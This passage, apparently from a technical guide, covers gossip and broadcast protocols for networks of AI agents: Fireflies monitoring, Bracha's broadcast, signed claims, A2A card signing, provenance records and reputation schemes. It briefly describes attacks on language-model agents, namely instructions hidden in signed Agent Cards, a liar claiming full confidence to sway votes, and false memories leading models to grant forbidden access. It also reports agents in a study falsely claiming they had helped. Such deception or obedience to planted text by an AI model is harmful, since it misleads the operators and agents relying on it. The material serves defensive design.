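M measures the network's packet loss to decide how many pings have to fail. If the network loses a share λ of packets, a healthy X appears to miss τ pings in a row with probability (2λ − λ²)^τ, because both the ping and the reply have to arrive. At 10% loss, requiring five failed pings would lead to a false accusation in about one in 4,000 cases, and requiring six in about one in 21,000.

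If M has crashed, the nearest live member before M on the ring takes over monitoring X. It may do so only once the other members also consider M crashed. Otherwise any corrupt member could accuse a distant victim by claiming that everyone in between had failed.

Suppose L signs "agent X is down" again. If L is not one of X's monitors, honest members discard the accusation. If L is one, X rebuts the accusation with a new note that also switches off the ring on which L monitors X. Honest members will then ignore further accusations from L on that ring.

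A member could misuse this switch by disabling all its honest monitors, and could then crash without anyone reporting it. Fireflies therefore uses 2t + 1 rings and lets each member disable at most t of them, where t is the number of corrupt monitors one member can tolerate and f is the number of faulty agents in the whole system. With seven rings, X can disable three and must keep four. If at most three of its monitors are corrupt, X can disable all the corrupt ones, and even if it disables honest ones instead, at least one honest monitor remains. One honest monitor is enough to report a crash, because any valid accusation that X fails to rebut will remove it.

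### How much lying Fireflies can tolerate

The design fails for a particular member if more than half of its monitors are corrupt. Johansen and colleagues treat each monitor as corrupt with the same independent probability and choose enough rings to make this unlikely for every member. For 1,000 agents and a 99% chance that no agent has a corrupt majority among its monitors, their method gives these numbers:

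| Share of live agents that are corrupt | Rings needed | Corrupt monitors each agent can cope with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 19 | 9 |
| 20% | 41 | 20 |

The running example, with 10 faulty agents in 1,000, needs only five rings. The required number grows with the logarithm of the population, so adding agents increases it only slightly. The share of corrupt agents has a much larger effect, and the method stops working as that share approaches one half.

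The assumption that corruption strikes at random may not hold, because the ring positions are public. An attacker who can break into agents of its choice could look up X's five monitors, take over three of them, and make repeated false accusations that X cannot fully silence. With all five, it could also hide X's failure. Five is still fewer than the 10 faulty agents that the system allows for among 1,000. Adding rings would force the attacker to take over more monitors, but the attack would work the same way.

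Fireflies also needs the honest members to stay connected and to exchange messages within a known time. Its members gossip only with their neighbors on a set of rings and refuse other connections, so corrupt members cannot all connect to the same victim. A new member learns of at least t + 1 randomly chosen contacts, or one trusted contact, before it relies on the membership list it receives. Otherwise a group of liars could give it a false list.

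### Fireflies under attack

Both papers tested two kinds of attack. In one, aggressive members accused others whenever the rules allowed it and refused to pass on rebuttals. In the other, passive members never reported crashed members or forwarded reports about them. In the 2006 simulations, with up to 256 members and up to 20% of them corrupt, neither attack succeeded, and traffic never exceeded twice its normal level.

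Johansen and colleagues then ran Fireflies on 280 machines of PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. A tenth of the members attacked aggressively and another tenth passively. The team shut down 80 members at 7 p.m. and restarted them 12 hours later. No member ever sent more than 500 bytes per second of Fireflies traffic.

A larger test in March 2012 used 376 machines and the same mix of attackers. Johansen and colleagues killed a quarter of the members without warning and brought them back about eight hours later. Honest members mostly sent less than 250 bytes per second, but about 500 at the peaks. False accusations rose whenever many members left or returned, because members then had new monitors and had not yet switched off the corrupt ones. At other times the attackers managed few false accusations.

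The test also had unplanned faults. Some machines could not receive the type of packet that carried pings, so they accused healthy neighbors. The neighbors rebutted the accusations and disabled the rings involved. In one run, two machines in China lost contact with the rest and formed a separate group, and Fireflies has no remedy for a split network.

In simulations for the 2015 paper, with up to 160 members and 10% attackers, every honest member ended with a correct list. With 20% attackers, some runs left honest members with different lists, although the designers had set the system up to tolerate 20%. Members were also crashing and making honest mistakes during the test, which used up the safety margin. An operator who expects 10% of agents to lie should therefore configure the system for more than 10%.

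These results are good evidence that the defenses work against crude attacks at moderate scale. The attackers were chosen at random and did not concentrate on one victim's monitors. The 2012 test also kept seven trusted starting machines free of corruption.

The protection also delays the removal of crashed members. With Δ set to 2.5 minutes, as in the 2012 test, a crashed member stays on the list for five minutes after the first accusation arrives. In the running example, with one round per second and 25 rounds allowed for gossip to reach everyone, the wait would be 50 seconds. An agent that cannot wait that long can ping X itself.

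### Limits on what one key can send

Signatures do not limit how many claims an agent makes. If L signs 100 different claims a second, all the signatures are valid, and honest agents will relay every claim. With the version of rumour-mongering that used 6.7 messages per site in Demers and colleagues' work, this comes to 670,000 messages per second across 1,000 agents, of which L itself sends a tiny part.

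Fireflies limits this in several ways. Members store only the latest note from each member and only one accusation per ring against any member. A corrupt member must wait for an accused neighbor to time out before it may accuse the next one, so its rate of false accusations is at most the number of rings divided by 2Δ. With five rings and a 2Δ timer of 50 seconds, that is one every ten seconds. A corrupt member can also keep the network busy by ignoring pings and then rebutting the accusations that follow, but everyone can see how many rebuttals it issues, and the CA can revoke the certificate of a member that issues far more than usual.

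A system with other kinds of claims needs a more general limit, which could be built into the sequence number. For example, each key might be allowed one claim per ten-second slot, with the slot's number as the claim's sequence number. Relays would drop any claim numbered for a future slot and any second claim from the same key for the same slot. L could still try to evade the limit by sending a different claim to each of 1,000 agents, all with the same number, so that no single agent saw too many. But those claims would conflict, and any two would prove that L had broken the rules.

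The limit must not delay reports of real emergencies. If a power failure takes out 20 machines, an honest monitor should not need 200 seconds to report them. Allowing several reports in one signed message, up to a fixed size, avoids this delay.

The same problem is worse in proof-of-stake blockchains, where a participant's influence depends on how much currency it holds. Signing extra messages takes almost no computation, so attackers can flood the network with them. *The Generals' Scuttlebutt* (2022) presents a gossip protocol for these systems that uses information from the blockchain to protect the network it runs on. The protocol's security proof assumes that honest participants hold a majority of the currency at stake.

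### Bracha's broadcast with four agents

Equivocation is harder to stop than an ordinary lie, because each agent sees only one version and finds nothing wrong with it. In the earlier example, C has tested X and reports to A, B and D. A faulty C could tell A and B that X is down but tell D that X is up, with a valid signature on each version.

In 1987 Gabriel Bracha published a method that stops honest agents from accepting different versions. It needs no signatures, only connections on which each agent knows who is at the other end. It also works without any limit on delays. With n agents, of which at most f are faulty, and n at least 3f + 1, it goes as follows:

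1. C sends its statement to all the agents, including itself.
2. Each agent sends an "echo" of the first statement it receives from C to everyone. It never echoes a second one.
3. An agent that receives matching echoes from more than (n + f)/2 agents sends everyone a "ready" message for that version. It also does so if it receives matching "ready" messages from f + 1 agents, even when it has too few echoes.
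4. An agent accepts a version once 2f + 1 agents have sent it "ready" messages for that version.

| Step | Rule | n = 4, f = 1 | n = 1,000, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "ready" because of echoes | more than (n + f)/2 | 3 | 506 |
| Send "ready" because of other "ready" messages | f + 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Accept | 2f + 1 | 3 | 21 |

If C is honest and D is the faulty one, A, B and C all echo "down". Each of them then has three echoes and sends "ready". Whatever D does, each then has three "ready" messages and accepts.

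Now suppose C is faulty and tells A and B "down" and D "up". The honest agents send two echoes of "down" and one of "up". If C adds nothing, neither version has three echoes and no agent accepts either. But C can send an echo of "down" to A alone. A then has three echoes and sends "ready". If C also sends "ready" to B, B has two "ready" messages, from A and C, and sends its own. D then has "ready" messages from A and B and sends one too. All three honest agents accept "down", including D, which first heard "up".

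The thresholds make this work. Any two groups of three agents, out of four, share at least two members, and at least one of those must be honest. Two versions therefore can't both collect three echoes, since an honest agent would have to echo both. Two "ready" messages always include at least one from an honest agent, so a liar can't start the process alone. If an agent has three "ready" messages, at least two came from honest agents, which send theirs to everyone. Every honest agent will therefore eventually receive the two it needs to send "ready" itself, and then the three it needs to accept.

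Bracha's method guarantees less than the agreement protocols for the Byzantine generals. If C is faulty, the honest agents may never accept anything, so they need another rule for how long to wait. But a claim from an honest agent takes only three steps however large f is, while the agreement protocols need at least f + 1 rounds. Neither approach protects against a C that tells everyone the same lie.

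It also requires each agent to send an echo and a "ready" message to every other agent, which makes about two million messages for one claim among 1,000 agents. For a claim like "agent X is down", that much traffic is justified only if the agents have to act together.

### Random samples for large systems

*Scalable Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) reduces the communication required by having each agent listen to a random sample of the others. The method has three layers.

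The bottom layer, Murmur, is gossip with signatures. Each agent picks a random set of peers. When it first receives a message with the sender's valid signature, it passes the message to all of them. Murmur makes sure every agent receives something, but a faulty sender can still spread two versions of a message.

In the middle layer, Sieve, each agent asks a random sample of agents, instead of everyone, to echo the version they received. It passes a version to the next layer only if enough of them echo it. Suppose 1,000 agents, 10 of them faulty, use samples of 100 and require 75 matching echoes. A faulty C sends "down" to half of the 990 honest agents and "up" to the other half, and the faulty agents echo whatever suits C. At most 505 agents then echo "down" to any one listener, and the chance that its sample includes at least 75 of them is about one in eight million. If C is honest, all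 990 honest agents echo the same version, and every sample contains at least 90 of them.

C can do better by sending "down" to about three quarters of the agents. Some samples will then contain 75 matching echoes and others will fall just short, so Sieve delivers the version to only part of the population. The top layer, Contagion, deals with this. An agent becomes ready for a version when Sieve delivers it, or when enough members of a second random sample are ready. It accepts the version when a larger share of a third sample is ready. In the same example, the two thresholds might be 30 and 75 out of 100. An agent that finds 75 ready can be almost certain that more than half the population is ready, in which case nearly every other agent will find at least 30 in its own sample and become ready too. This continues until everyone accepts. If only a few agents are ready at the start, readiness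 stops spreading and nobody accepts.

This uses Bracha's low threshold for joining and high threshold for accepting, but sets them as shares of a sample instead of fixed counts. An unlucky sample can mislead an agent, so the guarantee is no longer absolute. But the risk falls exponentially as the samples grow, and Guerraoui and colleagues calculated that systems with thousands of members can reduce it to 10⁻¹⁶. Their main calculations are for 1,024 agents, with 10% or 15% of them faulty.

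With three samples of 100, the 1,000 agents send about 300,000 echo and "ready" messages per claim, compared with two million for Bracha's method. The advantage grows with the population because, for a fixed risk, the samples need to grow only with its logarithm. A population of 10,000 agents would send about four million messages, compared with 200 million for Bracha's method. The sampling method adds two message steps to the gossip layer's delay.

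The calculations depend on keeping the samples secret. If the faulty agents knew which 100 agents A was listening to, C could send "down" to those and "up" to everyone else, and A would accept the wrong version. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore assume that attackers cannot see which honest agents communicate with each other, and suggest hiding this with onion routing, which sends messages through several relays under layers of encryption. They also assume that the attacker picks which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts, and that every agent can draw its samples evenly from the whole population. The last assumption is easy to meet if every agent has a full membership list, such as the one Fireflies maintains.

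### Two signed versions as proof

Bracha's method can stop C's conflicting claims from doing harm, but it cannot show that C is to blame. If A and B give different accounts of what C said, other agents cannot tell which of the three is lying. The same problem prevents three agents from reaching agreement when one of them is a traitor.

Signatures remove it. Suppose A holds "X is down" and B holds "X is up", both signed by C with sequence number 57. When A and B next compare what they have stored, they can put the two messages together and pass them on as one package. Any agent that receives the package makes four checks:

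1. Both signatures are valid.
2. Both come from C's key.
3. Both messages carry the number 57.
4. The two messages differ.

If all four hold, C has broken the rule of one claim per number. The receiver does not need to trust A, B or the relays, because none of them could have produced C's signature. The receiver can ignore C's other claims from then on and forward the package, which the CA can use as grounds for revoking C's certificate. Fireflies allows similar proof. If a member signs an accusation it was not entitled to make, the others can send that accusation to the CA as evidence against the signer.

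Gossip finds such conflicts quickly. Suppose C gives each version to just one agent and both spread by push. At first the two groups of holders double in size each round, and soon an agent from one contacts an agent from the other. Among 1,000 agents, the chance that this has happened is about 50% after five rounds and over 90% after six. The proof then needs up to 18 more rounds to reach everyone, so it will arrive too late for agents that act on C's claim at once. Agents can avoid this by waiting about 25 rounds after they first hear a claim before acting on it, which is the time gossip takes to reach everyone in the Fireflies example.

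To find a conflict, agents have to keep the signed original of each recent claim. Many gossip programs throw away any message whose number they have already seen without looking at its content, which would discard the evidence of a conflict. Replacing old claims with new ones can also destroy this evidence. If an agent deletes claim 57 as soon as claim 58 arrives, it can no longer show that there were two versions of 57.

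C leaves proof only if it signs two conflicting claims under the same number, and a careful liar will not do that. C can give the two versions different numbers, so that "X is down" under 57 and "X is up" under 58 look like an ordinary change in X's condition. It can also tell every agent the same lie, or send its claim to some agents and nothing to the rest.

An honest agent can sign two versions by accident. If it crashes and restarts from an old backup, it may use number 57 again for a new claim. Operators may also copy an agent to handle more work, and copies that run at the same time with one key will reuse each other's numbers. An agent should save its next number to disk before it signs, and each copy should have its own key. Other agents are still right to stop relying on a key that has signed two versions, because they can't tell whether the cause was an accident, a stolen key or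 a lie.

### What A2A signs and what it leaves unsigned

The A2A protocol for AI agents provides signatures only to protect the Agent Card, the file in which an agent describes itself. The card lists the agent's skills, its addresses and the credentials it requires. A client usually fetches the card before it has any other reason to trust the agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that someone who alters the card can send the client's work to a different machine, remove the login requirement or advertise skills the agent lacks.

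In *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Ghumare (2026) traces the signature field to version 0.3 of the protocol, from July 2025. Version 1.0 added exact rules for producing and checking signatures. These rules matter because two programs may write the same card differently, for example by changing the order of its fields or leaving out fields that have their default values. Even an extra space would make the signature fail. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the signer puts the card into a standard form before signing it, with its fields in a fixed order, no unnecessary spaces and the signatures themselves left out. The client rebuilds this form from the card it received and checks the signature against it.

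The specification makes signing cards optional and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card. In AG2, developers must turn on signing and checking separately. Ghumare urges them to check signatures because an unverified card gives them a URL that a stranger chose.

Checking a card's signature helps only if the client gets the public key from a source it trusts. A signature may include a web address for fetching the key. An attacker who replaces the whole card can therefore sign the new one with its own key and give an address for that key, and the signature will be valid. To prevent this, the client needs a list of trusted keys or addresses. Ghumare also warns that even a genuine signature does not show that its owner should be given the work. A dishonest agent can sign a card with instructions hidden in its descriptions, and these reach the client's language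 model when it reads the card.

The A2A specification defines no signature field for messages, tasks, status updates or results. Agents prove who they are when they connect, for example with an encrypted web connection and a password-like token. Habiba and Khan credit A2A with "secure provenance" through OAuth, a common system for issuing such tokens, but a token identifies the caller only to the receiving server. If B hears from C that X is down and passes this on to D, D knows that it is talking to B but has only B's word for what C said. Under A2A alone, a relay can change "up" to "down", and if C sends two versions, nobody can prove it later.

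An operator who wants to gossip over A2A therefore has to sign each claim separately. A2A messages can carry extra data under agreed extensions, so an agent could include the claim, its number, the origin's certificate and the signature, and relays would copy all four unchanged. The operator should mark the extension as required, because an agent that does not support an extension ignores it by default and would treat an unsigned or altered claim like any other.

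Tokens also make impersonation easier. Anyone who copies an agent's token can send messages as that agent until the token expires or the operator cancels it, and other agents cannot tell these messages from the real ones. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, created this risk in early 2026 when it exposed its agents' credentials. The A2A specification warns of a related risk when agents pass credentials along a chain, because every agent in the chain can read them. It recommends tying each credential to the agent that requested it, so that no other agent can use it.

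An agent can use a private key to prove its identity without sending the key to anyone. A draft submitted in February 2026 to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would apply this to Agent Cards. It would tie each card to a key and require whoever presents the card to prove possession of the matching private key, so a copied card would be useless by itself. An intruder who reads the private key from the agent's storage could still pass the test.

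## Recording source and confidence, and weighing a single report

Since L can put a valid signature on a lie, a receiver also needs to know how and when the agent that first made a claim got its information, and how reliable its method is. Habiba and Khan want each claim to carry its source, a confidence level and an expiry time. Khan and colleagues criticize A2A, MCP and similar standards for omitting provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on. Neither paper defines a format, so an operator has to design one.

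### The claim record

Suppose M, one of X's monitors, reports that X is down. The record could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it prevents | How a faulty agent could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | X: down (no reply to 5 pings in 10 seconds) | Receivers failing to match two reports of one failure | Using the agreed words after a single missed ping |
| Origin | M | Receivers counting a repeat as a new report | Presenting M's finding as its own |
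| Basis | Observed | Hearsay passing for a test | Writing "observed" for something it heard |
| Evidence | Times of the pings, X's latest note | Reports with nothing behind them | Inventing missed pings |
| Time and expiry | 12:00:00, void after 12:05:00 | Old news circulating for ever | Dating the claim ahead, or giving it a distant expiry |
| Confidence | Test detects 95% of failures, 1% false alarms | A guess passing for a certainty | Overstating the test's accuracy |
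| Relays passed | M to B, B to D | Copies through one relay passing for separate routes | Leaving out or inventing relays |

M signs every field except the last, which grows as the claim travels.

Gossip has no fixed message format, and Habiba and Khan warn that agents of different design may describe the same thing differently. If M writes "X is down" and D writes "can't reach X", a receiver has to guess whether they mean the same thing, because D's own link could be broken. If agents choose from a fixed list of statements, a program can compare their reports exactly. Agents can still add a free-text explanation, as long as receivers do not count it as part of the claim.

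An agent that reports X is up can include X's signed reply to the agent's latest ping as evidence. No agent can prove that a reply did not arrive, so a report that X is down always depends partly on the reporter's honesty.

Receivers can limit the effect of false dates with two rules. They reject any claim dated more than a few seconds ahead of their own clock, and they set a maximum lifetime for each type of claim, whatever expiry the origin wrote. With a five-minute limit, L has to sign its lie again every five minutes to keep it from expiring. An honest monitor has to renew a true report just as often, or the other agents will start sending work to a dead X again.

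### Hash-chained provenance

A relay could still lie about the route. A hash chain makes this harder because each relay signs a hash of everything it received, and any change to the earlier entries would produce a different hash.

1. M signs the claim and names B as the recipient.
2. B hashes the message it received, names D as the next recipient, and signs the hash together with D's name.
3. D does the same for the agent it contacts.
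4. The final receiver recomputes every hash, checks every signature, and checks that each signer is the recipient named in the entry before.

If D removes B from the route, the chain breaks, because M addressed its entry to B and D cannot forge M's signature. But if B and D are both faulty, they can hide any honest relays between them. In push gossip among 1,000 agents, a copy makes about five hops on average, so at roughly 100 bytes per entry, the chain adds about half a kilobyte to each message.

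Hashes can also link one claim to another. If B infers from M's report that X is down, B can include the hash of that report in its own claim, and receivers will see that both claims rest on the same test. Habiba and Khan call such links "source-chained digests".

An agent can also put the hash of its previous claim into each new one. This makes it harder for someone who steals its key to backdate claims, because a claim backdated to last Monday would have to contain the same hash as a claim the agent had already made. Any agent that kept the original claim could show that the two conflict. But L's lie can also have a perfect chain, because a chain shows only how a claim travelled, not whether it is true.

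### From one report to 49%

How far should M's report change a receiver's mind? Suppose X is down 1% of the time. M's test detects 95% of failures, and it gives a false alarm in 1% of the tests it makes while X is running. In 10,000 tests, X will be down in 100 and M will report 95 of those. X will be up in the other 9,900, and M will wrongly report 99 of them. Of M's 194 reports, 95 are true, so the probability that X is down is 95/194, or 49%:

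P(down | report) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

Most people would expect more from a test this accurate, but healthy agents are so much more common than failed ones that even rare false alarms add up. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Probability that X is down |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| X is down 0.1% of the time | 9% |
| X is down 10% of the time | 91% |
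| False alarms in 0.1% of tests | 91% |
| 1% chance that the reporter is a liar who always reports X down | 33% |
| The receiver knows only that at least one of five monitors reported X | 17% |

The last row matters for gossip because five monitors have five chances to raise a false alarm. If all 1,000 agents tested X while it was running, about ten would wrongly report it down, so hearing that some agent thinks X is down would be almost no evidence that it is. A small, fixed set of monitors, as in Fireflies, makes each report more informative.

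Whether 49% is enough to act on depends on the costs. An agent should act when the probability exceeds

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing).

If duplicating X's work does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dead agent's tasks undone does 10, the threshold for treating X as dead is 1/11, or 9%. If the harms are reversed, it is 91%. At confidence levels between the two, an agent can take a step that does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as holding back new work for X while it pings X.

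### Why a receiver should not copy a stated confidence

It is better for M to send its test's error rates and let each receiver do this calculation than to do it itself and send "X is down, 49% sure". Suppose A has seen X overheat and already puts the chance of failure at 10%. If A copies M's 49%, it ignores what it saw, because that number combines the test result with M's own starting assumption. If A applies the error rates to its own 10%, it gets 91%.

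*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a confidence value may pass unchanged from one agent to another but lose its connection to what it describes. For example, if M is 95% sure that five pings failed, it should be much less sure that X is down.

A faulty agent can also attach any confidence to a claim. A receiver can protect itself by tracking how often each origin's claims at a given confidence turned out to be true. If only 60% of the claims that B called 95% certain were true, A should not treat the next one as 95% certain.

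### How confidence changes along the way

An ordinary program can copy a record exactly, but an agent built on a language model often reads a message and writes a new one. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 calls to one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, with an instruction at each step to share the important parts with the next agent. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived. The town's name always survived, while quotations and percentages vanished quickly. Hedges had a half-life of one step, so most would disappear within gossip's usual five hops.

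In another experiment they used ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4 after relaying. Hesitant versions gained up to 1.8 points and confident ones lost up to 2.6. So relaying can lower confidence as well as raise it, and it erases the difference between a guess and a firm finding.

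Storing a claim can have a similar effect. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that condense an agent's conversations into stored facts. In every trial, both turned a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, while a store that kept the original words did not.

Kwon then had five language models decide on access requests from Alice, who was only allowed to view files. When the prompt stated as fact that Alice was an administrator, all five models approved 81% of the requests. Adding a forged official source made no difference, but changing the wording to "probably an admin" cut approvals to between 0% and 40%. The models responded to how confident the sentence sounded and mostly ignored its source. In the test with mem0, marking the stored fact as unverified reduced wrong approvals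 from 72% to between 28% and 52%. Telling the models not to trust the memory stopped wrong approvals, but they refused to decide even when the memory was correct. Three of the models also had a reliable directory to check, and these made no mistakes. The scenarios were few and artificial, so the percentages are not estimates of real error rates.

In a further test, Alice really had been an administrator, but lost the role in a conversation that the memory product never received. The agent still approved about 70% of the requests, because nothing in the stored fact showed its age. An expiry time would have helped, but only if a program had enforced it. Ordinary software should copy the record's fields unchanged, delete expired claims and do the arithmetic, then pass the result to the language model.

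Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe a related loss. If an agent hesitates between two options and passes on only its choice, the next agent cannot tell that the decision was difficult. Adding a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. They also argue that a single number is not enough, because it does not give the reason for the doubt. If the reason is a weak network link to X, the next agent should ping X from somewhere else, but if it is an ambiguous log entry, the agent should examine the log more closely. They propose sending part of the model's internal state instead. The basis and evidence fields carry less information, but any agent can read them.

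### Whether a language model's confidence tracks its accuracy

An operator can measure how often a ping gives false alarms. But when an agent built on a language model concludes from log entries that X has failed, the model's own estimate of its confidence may be the only number available. The model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. The models gave themselves a 34.2% chance of guessing a person's age at death to within a year, but the real chance was 9.6%. On easy questions they were underconfident. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer,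 estimated their chances much better than ordinary chat models did. On the lifespan questions, their confidence was off by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15 for chat models. The models were also overconfident when judging answers supplied to them, about half of which were invented. Judging supplied answers is closer to what a receiver of gossip has to do.

A well-calibrated confidence number is not necessarily useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. If a model is right 79% of the time and always says "79%", the number doesn't help a receiver pick out the wrong answers.

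The Brier score takes both problems into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guessing strategy. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test. The same "90% sure" can therefore mean different things from two agents. Its meaning can also change when an operator switches an agent to a new model, so receivers should restart their tallies after a switch.

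A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity. Stated confidence followed a nearly unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal signal made it much more accurate. An operator can make this adjustment for agents whose models it runs, but it cannot inspect a stranger's agent, which could send a made-up reading.

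### Weighting votes by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, built confidence into a voting method called CP-WBFT. It works in three steps:

1. Each agent answers a question and gets a confidence score. The score comes either from asking the model or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.
2. Each agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor has a higher score.
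3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average score. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

They tested it with seven agents, six of which they classed as Byzantine. With internal scores and every agent connected to every other, average accuracy rose from 14% to 100% on both school mathematics and safety questions. Stated confidence worked less well, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% in mathematics and from 26% to 30% on the safety questions.

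These results are weak evidence about liars. Each task had only ten questions, which the team picked because a stronger model did well on them and a weaker one did badly. The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that reported their confidence as asked. The voting rule is also easy to exploit. If 999 agents say X is up with an average confidence of 0.95, and L alone says X is down with a confidence of 1, the rule accepts L's claim.

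Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tried this attack by having one of seven agents send a weaker model's answers and always claim a confidence of 1. Average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69% to 14% when all the agents were connected. Stronger models did not help. Four agents running GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem in a mathematics competition on their own, but got only 10% right after exchanging answers with three lying agents.

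Lee and colleagues propose ignoring the confidence that senders report. Each receiver instead scores the answers itself, discards up to f of the lowest-scoring ones that it rates below its own, and then reconsiders its answer. Accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed at 69.5%, and the GPT-5.6-sol agents still got 93% right. With seven agents and six rounds, the method needs 91 model calls per question. An overconfident receiver may also discard correct answers.

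The method suits mathematics because a receiver can check an answer by reasoning about it. But a model cannot tell whether agent X is running just by reasoning about the report "agent X is down".

### Three ways to compute a reputation

If a receiver cannot test a claim, it can still consider the origin's past. The simplest estimate is the beta formula, named after a probability distribution:

score = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2).

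The extra numbers act as one imaginary correct claim and one imaginary wrong one, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. A single correct claim raises its score to 0.67 rather than 1.

EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, also uses other agents' opinions. Each agent counts its good experiences with every peer, subtracts the bad ones and replaces negative totals with zero. It then scales the totals so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. The system combines these opinions, giving more weight to those of trusted agents, until the result settles at

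t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap,

where t lists the overall trust in each agent and C is the table of individual opinions. The list p divides trust among a few agents that the operator has chosen in advance, and a is the weight they receive, for example 0.1.

In GossipSub, each agent privately scores the peers it is connected to, mainly on how well they relay messages. A peer gains points for delivering new messages first. It loses points for failing to deliver its share, sending invalid messages, or using the same internet address as many other peers. If a peer's score falls too low, the agent drops it as a regular peer and eventually ignores it.

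### Testing reputations on liars

Suppose L makes 98 true reports and then lies. Under the beta formula, its score is 0.99 when the lie arrives and still 0.98 after other agents discover it. In EigenTrust, one bad experience among 98 good ones makes just as little difference. Unless the operator adds its own rule, GossipSub may even raise L's score, because it counts a false claim with a valid signature as a useful delivery.

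Giving old claims less weight makes scores respond faster. If a receiver multiplies the old counts by 0.9 whenever it adds a new claim, L's score is 0.92 before its first lie, 0.83 after one lie and 0.76 after two. But this also keeps honest agents from scoring above 0.92. And no formula can lower L's score before the first lie, so limits on what a single report can trigger must also apply to agents with good records.

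An agent may also get a high score without testing anything. If X is down 1% of the time, an agent that always says X is up will be right 99% of the time. Receivers should instead measure what share of real failures an agent reported and how often it raised a false alarm. The earlier calculation uses these two rates.

False accusations are most dangerous when agents add each other's complaints to their own counts. Suppose A has checked 20 claims from an honest agent, B, and all were true, so B's score is 0.95. If ten liars each report one wrong claim by B, the score falls to 0.66. If each reports ten, it falls to 0.17. A can avoid this by counting only claims it has checked itself, or complaints that come with proof, such as two conflicting messages signed by B. But among 1,000 agents, A may have checked only one or two claims from most of the others.

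EigenTrust resists accusations better, because a liar can only withhold its own trust, but it is more vulnerable to false praise. Suppose the ten faulty agents give all their trust to one another, and the honest agents give 1% of theirs to the group. With a = 0.1 and only honest agents on the operator's list, the group ends up with 8% of all trust. Without that list, the group would eventually hold all the trust, since trust would flow in and never leave. In GossipSub, agents do not share scores, so accusations and praise have no effect on the scores.

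An agent with a bad record can also rejoin under a new name. Under the beta formula, this raises its score whenever the old score is below 0.5. GossipSub starts newcomers at zero, so an agent with a negative score also benefits from rejoining. It keeps peers' scores for a while after they disconnect, but it cannot match an old score to a peer that returns with a new key. EigenTrust gives strangers no trust, so an agent gains nothing by changing its name, but honest newcomers also start without any trust.

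A compromise is to give newcomers a low score and raise it as their claims prove correct. If the formula is (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 10), a newcomer starts at 0.1 and needs eight correct claims to reach 0.5. The certificate authority can also limit new names, for example by refusing another certificate to a company whose agents have broken the rules.

### Agents that gossip about each other's conduct

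In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents built on language models can create reputations through gossip. In their system, ALIGN, agents write to a public log that everyone can read, instead of contacting random peers. In the main game, each round pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can give up a small amount to give the recipient a larger benefit, but the two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favor. The recipient then posts a comment on the donor's behavior in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

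Each agent had instructions to maximize its own rewards. Without gossip, agents based on six of the eight models never helped anyone, and those based on the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, agents helped 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues proved that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation if the game has no fixed end and they value later rewards enough. But in games with a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, since a good reputation would be worth nothing after the last round.

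ALIGN also coped with some dishonest agents. In one test, two agents never helped, praised each other and falsely criticized the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the pair, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping them. In another test, donors could post false reports about their own conduct. The strong reasoning models stayed honest and cooperative, while some weaker ones refused to help, claimed they had helped, and earned less in the end.

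When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written comments with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which was good. Even when told, several models did worse than with full comments. The fixed fields in a claim record therefore need agreed meanings, and the record may benefit from a written explanation beside them.

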